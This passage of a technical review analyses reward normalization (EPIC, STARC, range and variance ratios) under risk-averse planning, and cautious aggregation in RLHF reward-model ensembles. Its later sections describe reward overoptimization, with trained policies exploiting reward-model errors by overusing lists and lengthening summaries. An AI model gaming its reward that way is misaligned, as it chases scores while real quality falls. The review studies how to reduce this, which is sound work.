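V(s) is the return of a fixed policy from state s, and S' is now drawn from the environment's transition probabilities. This is shaping with V as the potential, so the canonical return of any policy is its return minus the fixed policy's. Skalse and colleagues used the uniformly random policy in their experiments. In the two-reward example, that policy mixes the two actions evenly, and an agent that maximizes CVaR at alpha = 0.5 would copy it, as it would any other fixed policy. The canonical form makes the result invariant, but the researcher's choice of fixed policy still determines it.

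EPIC has two drawbacks for this purpose. It averages over transitions that may be impossible in the environment. Also, as *STARC* points out, its canonical form does not remove S'-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states without changing any return but can change the size of the canonical reward, and hence the scale after division. The canonical form in *STARC* avoids this second problem by averaging over the next state.

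According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), computing the averages in EPIC requires evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. In a reward posterior, the values there come mostly from the prior. These values could add an arbitrary shift to each sample, the kind of shift the normalization was supposed to remove.

A related problem can arise when researchers estimate EPIC's averages from limited data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the term that shaping leaves behind in the canonical reward, gamma × (E[Phi(S)] − E[Phi(S')]). This term is zero if S and S' have the same distribution, and otherwise a constant. The constant does not affect EPIC's distance, because the last step computes a correlation. It would affect a CVaR planner, because a constant that differs between sampled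 reward functions is an uncertain offset.

STARC distances are also hard to estimate accurately. In a version of the Reacher environment, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance to a random reward was 1.38, and to the negative of the original it was 1.71. They suggest that summing absolute values made all the noise positive. The order of the distances was still right, which was enough for their purpose. But a planner that relied on these estimates for normalization would have treated the two equivalent rewards as different.

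After canonicalization, any norm restores invariance, but different norms can give the samples different relative sizes. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 combinations of canonical form, norm and distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random decision processes. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for their canonical form with the L2 norm and 0.873 with the L1 norm. These results favor the L1 norm for comparing two rewards, but they don't show which norm is best for combining 2,000 of them.

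### Ranges and variances of returns

Skalse and colleagues prove in *STARC* that the return range, the best attainable return minus the worst, is a norm on canonical rewards. Their main theorems also use this range. They show that if two rewards are close in STARC distance, then choosing one policy over another based on the wrong reward lowers the true return by at most a small fraction of its range.

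The returns need a common zero, for example at the worst policy, because dividing by the range does not remove the offset. Moving the zero to the best policy lowers every normalized return by 1 under every reward, so the same policies maximize CVaR. With the zero there, each normalized return is the negative of the normalized regret, so maximizing CVaR is the same as minimizing the average of the worst normalized regrets.

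In the two-reward example, the normalized return is p under R1 and 1 − p under R2, so the best p is 1/2. Adding 20 to the returns under R2, or multiplying them by 4, does not change the normalized returns. Their mean is 1/2 for every p, so the risky action no longer has the higher mean. With two actions, range normalization assigns 1 to the better action under each reward and 0 to the other, so an action's mean normalized return is the probability that it is the better action.

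Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot to tell when it has seen enough demonstrations. They argued that nobody can interpret a regret threshold in raw reward units when rewards are equivalent under scaling and shifting. They use a slightly different ratio, dividing regret by the difference between the best return and the return of a uniformly random policy. A value of 0.3 means that the robot's policy gives up 30% of what the best policy gains over acting at random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once the VaR of this ratio, at alpha = 0.95, is below a threshold that the user sets.

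Like the earlier bound by Brown and Niekum, their method allows for sampling error, but it uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. In a 5-by-5 gridworld, the bounds were close to zero after five or six demonstrations. In a study with 11 participants and a threshold of 0.3, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld's states. A rule that waits for the policy to stop changing needed 45%, and one that checks the policy against held-out demonstrations needed 64%. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. These experiments support the stopping rule as a whole, but they do not show how much the normalization contributed, because they include no comparison with unnormalized regret.

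Two other parts of the same paper are not invariant. For users who already have a baseline policy, Trinh and colleagues propose percent improvement:

(policy's return − baseline's return) / baseline's return

The scale cancels in this measure, but the offset does not. With the safe action as the baseline, the risky action's improvement under R2 is −100%. After we add 20 to the returns, it is −13%. If we subtract 10 from the returns under R1, the risky action returns 0 and the safe action −6. The risky action's improvement is then 6/(−6), or −100%, although it is the better action. The measure therefore needs a positive baseline return and a meaningful zero point.

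The other is their rule for choosing which state to ask about. The robot selects the state with the highest VaR of unnormalized regret, and the researchers consider normalization unnecessary for comparing states. That is true for a single reward, because every state's regret has the same divisor. But each sample in a posterior has its own divisor, so normalizing can change which state ranks highest. Suppose one state has regrets of 2 and 0 under two samples, another has regrets of 0 and 1, and the samples' divisors are 10 and 1. The first state has the higher worst regret before division (2 against 1), but the second has the higher worst regret after it (0.2 against 1).

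Another option is to give the returns under each reward the same variance. This has been debated most in moral philosophy, where a person may give some credence to several moral theories whose values have no common unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue for giving each theory's values the same variance across the options so that the theories have equal influence. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied the idea to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Both works add up values weighted by credence, so the choice depends on each theory's scale but not its offset. CVaR also requires a zero point for each reward, which centring the returns at their mean provides.

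The next table gives the best p in the two-reward example at lambda = 0 and alpha = 0.5. The last column adds a third action that returns −90 under R1 and 0 under R2. Both other actions return at least as much under each reward, and the agent never takes the third.

| Treatment of returns | Original | 20 added under R2 | R2 multiplied by 4 | Third action added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
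| Scaled to unit length | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Divided by the range, zero not moved | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Worst at 0, best at 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.057 |
| Mean at 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Regret divided by best minus random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

### What the ratios cost

The last column shows the main drawback of these ratios. Adding the third action changes neither the other two actions nor the evidence, but it raises the return range under R1 from 6 to 100. The difference in return between the risky and the safe action, which was the whole range before, is now 6% of it. As a result, R1 has little influence, and the agent almost always takes the safe action.

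Unnormalized regret to the optimum also depends on unused options, but only on those that are best under some reward. Range normalization adds a dependence on the worst ones. In a decision process, the worst policy is usually absurd. In the red and white gridworld, it keeps the agent on red cells forever, for a total penalty of up to 20 times that of one red cell, whereas the sensible routes differ by only a few cells. Range normalization therefore puts the candidate rewards on a common scale according to how much they penalize behaviour that nobody is considering.

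Variance is less sensitive than the range to a single extreme option, but it depends on how many times each option is listed. If the risky action appears twice in the two-reward example, the mean return moves towards that action's return under both rewards, and the best p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Listing an option twice does not change the range. Computing a variance over policies instead of actions also requires choosing a probability distribution over policies.

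The range of returns also depends on the environment. A reward that penalizes breaking glass has a large range in a room full of glass and a small one in a room with a single glass in a corner. Dividing by the range would make the penalty for breaking that single glass as large as the penalty for breaking every glass in the full room. EPIC's norm avoids this because it uses a fixed distribution over transitions instead of the returns in one environment.

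Dividing by the range also inflates rewards under which the choice of policy hardly matters. If the best policy returns 5.01 and the worst returns 5.00, range normalization gives this reward as much influence as one with returns of 10 and 0. If all policies return exactly 5, the range is zero and division is impossible, but the reward has no effect on the choice anyway. A tiny change in a sampled reward can therefore move it from no influence to full influence. A planner could ignore rewards whose range is below some minimum, but the minimum would have to be in reward units, so the planner's choices would again depend on scale.

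The additional computation is modest in small problems. For each sampled reward R_i, BROIL's linear program would use

(R_i · u − best_i) / (best_i − worst_i)

in place of the return R_i · u. Since best_i and worst_i don't depend on the policy, the expression stays linear in the occupancies u, apart from a constant. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning solves for the best policy at every proposal anyway. The worst return requires solving one more decision process per sample, with the sign of the reward reversed. Trinh and colleagues' ratio avoids even that, because with linear rewards the random policy's return is a dot product with its feature counts. Neither ratio is practical on Atari games, for the same reason that Bayesian REX bounds return instead of regret.

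A cheaper ratio uses two fixed policies, for instance the demonstrator's and a random one:

(policy's return − random return) / (demonstrator's return − random return)

This needs only three sets of feature counts and no planning. It is invariant to scale, offset and shaping if all three policies have the same starting states, and it doesn't depend on the best or worst policy. But it assumes that the demonstrator's advantage over random behaviour has the same value under every candidate reward. It also reverses the order of policies under any sample in which the demonstrator does worse than random, so a planner would have to discard those samples. In the two-reward example, no pair of different policies would work, because R1 and R2 rank any two policies in opposite orders.

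### Normalizing before or after sampling

All these results take the list of samples as given. Normalizing the list afterwards does not undo the effect of scale on the sampling. In the earlier calculation with one demonstrated choice of the risky action, dividing R2 by 10 lowered the posterior probability of R1 from 95% to 70%. Normalizing turns both versions of R2 into the same reward, but its probability is 5% if we started from the original R2 and 30% if we started from the scaled-down one.

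To avoid this, the sampler must normalize each proposal before computing its likelihood. Samplers that keep w at unit norm already do this for scale. With range normalization, the gap between the two actions would be 1 under both rewards, and the likelihood would depend only on beta. At beta = 3, one choice of the risky action would raise the probability of R1 to 95%, whatever the original scale of R2.

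The inverse temperature then changes meaning and describes how often the demonstrator errs relative to everything at stake under that reward, so a demonstrator makes no more mistakes when little is at stake than when much is. That may be a poor model of people. The prior must also assign probabilities to whole equivalence classes, and no normalization determines those probabilities.

### Counting wins instead of measuring them

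The other way to restore invariance is to use only comparisons that have the same result under all equivalent rewards. Whether a policy beats a baseline under a given reward does not depend on that reward's scale or offset, so the posterior probability of beating the baseline is invariant as long as the samples' weights stay fixed.

In an existing method, the sign of the VaR of baseline regret is invariant without any normalization, although its size depends on the units of the sampled rewards. At alpha = 0.95, the VaR is zero or more exactly when the policy does at least as well as the baseline with probability 0.95 or more.

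Rescaling individual rewards can change the sign of CVaR. Suppose a policy's return minus the baseline's is −3, 4, 5 and 6 under four equally likely rewards. At alpha = 0.5, CVaR is the average of −3 and 4, or 0.5. Doubling the first reward changes −3 to −6 and CVaR to −1, so the policy no longer appears to be an improvement. Positive rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the sign only when the tail holds a single sample or all the values in the tail have the same sign.

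But the probability of winning, like VaR, doesn't depend on how large the worst losses are. This weakness is unavoidable here, because counting wins discards the size of every win and loss. Both measures are also hard to maximize in general.

Without a fixed baseline, counting wins may not give a consistent order. Suppose three equally likely reward functions rank policies A, B and C as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

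Ratios and counts against a baseline are not invariant across the larger class of rewards that share only their optimal policies. For example, three actions might return 10, 6 and 0 under one reward and 10, 1 and 0 under another. The first action is optimal under both, but range normalization gives 1, 0.6 and 0 for the first reward and 1, 0.1 and 0 for the second. No choice of scale and offset can make them equal, because the middle return lies at a different fraction of the range. A baseline that picks the best or the worst action with equal probability has an expected return of 5, so the middle action beats it under the first reward and loses to it under the second.

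All rewards in the class have the same optimal policies. An agent could therefore make an invariant choice by maximizing the probability that its policy is optimal. But it would never choose a compromise that is optimal under none of its candidate rewards, such as the middle action in the earlier three-action example.

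## Reward-model ensembles for language models

When training language models, developers usually use an ensemble in place of a reward posterior. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry likelihood on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked the better one. Sampling from a posterior over all the model's weights would be far too slow, so they train several copies on the same comparisons with different random seeds and treat the copies as sampled rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. An ensemble only roughly approximates a posterior, because the copies differ mainly through chance in training and are weighted equally, with no explicit prior.

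In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In RLHF, reinforcement learning trains the model to write higher-scoring answers, usually with a KL penalty that discourages it from moving far from its starting point. Both methods can cause overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

Developers use cautious scores to prevent this. One option is the lowest score any model in the ensemble gives the answer. Another is the mean score minus a multiple of the variance or standard deviation across models. A third is CVaR. With five models, CVaR is the lowest score at alpha = 0.8 and the average of the two lowest at alpha = 0.6.

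These rules apply to each answer separately, whereas BROIL computes CVaR once, for a policy's whole return. Suppose one model scores a policy's answers to two prompts at 0 and 10, and another scores them at 10 and 0. The policy averages 5 under both models, but taking the minimum score for each answer gives an average of 0.

### A constant for each prompt and model

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For each prompt, any constant can therefore be added to all of one ensemble model's scores without changing that model's preference probabilities, and the constant can differ between models.

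Suppose model 1 scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and model 2 scores them at 0 and 0.5. The minimum score is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so a policy that maximises the minimum chooses B. Adding 3 to both of model 2's scores for this prompt gives 3 and 3.5, which fits the comparisons equally well. The minimum is now 2 for A and 1 for B, so the policy chooses A. The table shows other rules, including the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried, with k = 1.

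| Score | A, original | B, original | A, after adding 3 | B, after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.38 | 1.47 |
| Entropic risk measure | 0.57 | 0.72 | 2.38 | 1.61 |

Only the mean selects the same answer in both cases, because the constants raise the mean score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. With two models, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the minimum, so the answer it selects also changes.

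A difference in scale between the models can change even the choice based on the mean. Multiplying model 2's original scores by 4 gives 0 and 2, and B then has the higher mean. The choice based on the minimum also depends on scale, and dividing the shifted scores of 3 and 3.5 by 4 switches it from A back to B. Like the entropic measure, the variance penalty depends on the unit that all the models share, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

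If the constants vary much more than the scores otherwise do, the ensemble's minimum is the score from whichever model has the lowest constant for that prompt. Best-of-n sampling then does no better on average than with a single reward model, provided the constants are unrelated to the models' quality. A penalty on the standard deviation has less effect as the constants grow, for the same reason that CVaR becomes risk-neutral under a large random offset.

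A penalty on the variance behaves differently. If model i has the constant C_i, the variance of an answer's scores r_i becomes

Var(r_i + C_i) = Var(r_i) + Var(C_i) + 2 Cov(r_i, C_i)

Var(C_i) is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The covariance also vanishes if the constants are unrelated to the scores and the ensemble is large, but rarely with only five models. If the standard deviation across models is d for the estimated gap between two answers and t for the constants, the covariance terms change the difference between the two variances by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8dt. At d = 0.5 and t = 3, a penalty of half the variance shifts the comparison by about 0.6 in an arbitrary direction.

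### The ensembles of 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining an ensemble's rewards, namely the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, either by best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers or by reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm.

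With best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization in both cases, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. Even so, with noisy labels all three rules beat the single models about equally often (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty), which suggests that most of the gain came from using five models rather than from risk aversion.

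Caution mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, win rates were 50.8% for the mean, 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to either the minimum or the variance penalty prevented overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

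Coste and colleagues do not describe aligning the models' constants or scales before combining them. The constants were not overwhelmingly large, because the minimum did better in best-of-n than a single model, which it could not have done otherwise. The five models started from the same pretrained network, which may have kept the constants similar. Label noise may also have helped fix the scale. If judges err 25% of the time on every pair, the best-fitting reward gap between two answers is at most log 3, or about 1.1. Without label noise, the gap would have no limit for a model that could reproduce all the labels, as with an error-free demonstrator.

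Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and minimum across reward models are "meaningless" if the models' scores for a prompt are offset by different constants. They therefore added a training penalty equal to 0.01 times the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty is smallest when the scores sum to zero, and it does not depend on the difference between them.

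In the example, this changes the scores for A and B to 0.5 and −0.5 under model 1, and to −0.25 and 0.25 under model 2. A then has the higher minimum, whether or not model 2 started with the extra 3. But this treatment also depends on a choice of reference, here the average of the two training answers. If we instead subtracted B's score under each model, B would score 0 and A would have a minimum of −0.5, so B would have the higher minimum.

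When each model's scores are measured relative to the average for a pair of answers, the two answers have opposite scores under every model, so their standard deviations across models are equal. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore can't change the choice between them, though it can affect comparisons with other answers. On new prompts, the scores need not be centred, so the additive constants depend on how each network generalizes. Eisenstein and colleagues don't describe a corresponding correction for scale.

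They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, or 25 per size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The table shows how often ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models at the largest size led to answers that beat the original language model's, as judged by a still larger reward model.

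| Score | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining did worse, scoring 87.3% on summaries when using the mean. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only on summaries, and only with smaller reward models.

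The mean's lead over the minimum may come partly from constants that the penalty did not remove, which can affect the minimum but not the mean. It may also arise because the minimum uses only one of the five scores for each answer. An ensemble trained without the penalty would help separate these explanations, but the researchers do not report one.

No aggregation rule can correct an error that all the models make. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Training also doubled the length of summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors but do not eliminate it.

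### A learned distribution with a fixed zero

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, replaced the ensemble with a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards. Their method, UA-PbRL, is for preference data in which some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in few. It has three parts:

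- A neural network gives each trajectory a Beta distribution over its probability of beating an average trajectory. The two parameters act like counts of wins and losses, so the distribution is wide for rarely compared trajectories.
- A reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step. Training pulls its samples towards the rewards that best fit the comparisons and the Beta prior together.
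- A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the distribution of total reward and chooses actions to maximize its CVaR.

The rewards of all trajectories must sum to zero, so a trajectory's reward is its log odds of beating an average trajectory (2.2 for a 90% chance). The Bradley-Terry model, with its temperature fixed at 1, sets the unit of reward, and the prior keeps the scale finite. With one comparison and a uniform prior on the winning probability, Xu and colleagues' objective gives the winner a reward of 0.53 and the loser −0.53, whereas maximum likelihood would make the gap between them infinite.

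All sampled rewards therefore use the same zero and unit. For language models, however, judges never compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt has its own constant. A single condition on the sum cannot fix all these constants, so the prior has to. With a uniform prior, two answers to a prompt that appear in only one comparison get opposite rewards, much as under Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty. With the learned prior, each prompt's zero depends on the counts that the network predicts.

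It is unclear whether the predicted spread is a posterior standard deviation. The training loss, as written, is the squared difference between a sampled reward and its target, so any spread around the target increases the loss. The remaining spread presumably comes from incomplete training or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. In a gridworld, however, the model did learn a larger spread in the region that the researchers had made risky.

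They also tested UA-PbRL on simulated robots that could take a route through a risky region. The table shows results for a four-legged robot across 100 episodes and four seeds.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean of worst 10 episodes | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference-based learning | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| UA-PbRL with a uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 |
| UA-PbRL without CVaR | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
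| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |

Both the learned prior and CVaR improved the worst episodes. However, the robot's movements in the risky region were random, and CVaR in this method accounts for randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty about the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accounting for each.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on preferences about safety and helpfulness. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers on 280 test prompts in 14 categories of harm, and report that UA-PbRL reduced harmful answers relative to ordinary RLHF. In their main experiments, they vary the prior and the risk measure, but not the offset or scale of the rewards.

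### Cheaper ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Later work has mostly tried to estimate uncertainty with fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in the last layer, ensembles whose members differ in small added sets of weights (LoRA), and methods that average the weights of several reward models. Weight averaging produces a single model, so the choice between answers to one prompt no longer depends on any constants, but there is no disagreement between models to penalize.

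*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on a shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. The results appear in two plots, partly because the reward scales differed. Differences in scale can therefore be large enough to hinder comparison, but the study does not test how they affect a cautious score.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates from ensembles or prompted language models in policy optimization. If uncertainty is measured as the spread of the models' raw scores for one answer, differences in their additive constants inflate it. Some methods in *RewardUQ*'s overview instead use the gap between two answers' scores. This gap does not depend on the constant, but it measures uncertainty about which answer a judge would prefer, not about the reward.

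Like Bayesian REX, a Bayesian reward model can infer a distribution over only the last layer's weights, which gives each answer a mean score and a variance without training several models. A feature shared by all answers to a prompt adds the same uncertainty to each, as in Zhu and colleagues' two-action example, where the penalties without a reference were 10.05 and 10 at f = 1. The squares of these penalties are about 101 and 100, and their difference of about 1 is the same as with a reference. A penalty on the variance would therefore remain effective where a penalty on the standard deviation weakens, provided the uncertainty about the shared feature is independent of the other uncertainty.

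*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes best-of-n sampling that picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. It proves that the expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Such a bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated reward, so an uncertain feature shared by all the answers would make the choice less cautious unless the rewards are measured against a reference.

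*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several cautious scores from the entropic risk measure, −(1/k) log E[exp(−kr)]. The measure approaches the mean as k approaches zero and the minimum as k grows without limit. If r is normally distributed, it equals the mean minus k/2 times the variance.

Adding a constant C to one model's scores multiplies that model's term in the average by exp(−kC). This affects the choice of answer in the same way as multiplying the model's posterior probability by that factor. In the example with k = 1, adding 3 to model 2's scores reduces its relative weight to about a twentieth of its previous value. If the constants are independent of the scores, the entropic measure is the sum of a part that depends on the scores and a part that depends on the constants, and the second part is the same for every answer.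 The entropic measure therefore remains risk-averse under a large independent offset, while CVaR does not. An ensemble of five models can only approximate this independence.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting k to 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty, though they note that the two need not be linked. At a KL weight of 0.01, k would be 100 and the variance penalty would be 50 times the variance. Coste and colleagues used that KL weight and got good results with a penalty of only 0.5 times the variance. At k = 100, adding a constant of only 0.023 to one model's scores would reduce that model's weight to a tenth. The formula for normal distributions can also be too pessimistic. For scores of 2 and 0 and k = 10, it gives −4, lower than either score. The paper by Hahami and colleagues contains no experiments and does not discuss constants that differ between models.

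### Centring scores on each prompt

Developers often centre rewards for other reasons, such as to stabilise training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions doing this by subtracting a running mean. If the mean covers many prompts, subtracting it removes each model's overall constant but not the differences between prompts.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, standardizes scores within each task. It groups attempts by outcome, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the offset and the scale, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method has only one set of scores, but one could standardize each member of an ensemble this way. In the example, both models would then give their preferred answer 0.71 and the other −0.71. The two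 answers would tie under both the minimum and the mean, because standardizing two scores preserves only which one is higher.

The closest published test of prompt constants used single reward models, not ensembles. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the best 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts, as a developer might when choosing training data. They then subtracted from each answer's score the mean score of 12 separately generated answers to the same prompt. This preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but can change which prompts the selected answers come from.

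On 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the uncentred scores selected answers with an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centring replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models. The constants therefore contain useful information about quality, even though training only on pairwise preferences does not determine them. They are not random, because the network that produces them generalizes across prompts.

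This loss is not a reason to avoid centring when the system only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting each ensemble member's mean score on a common set of reference answers would make the minimum across members independent of the constants added to their scores, without changing how any member ranks the answers. It would not change the scales, and the system's choice would depend on which reference answers the developer used.

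Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues report changing one member's constants or scale to see how the cautious choice responds. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments do not involve ensembles. Researchers could run such a test for best-of-n without new training by adding random constants to the stored scores or rescaling one model's scores. They could then record how often the selected answer changes and whether human judges like the new answer less.
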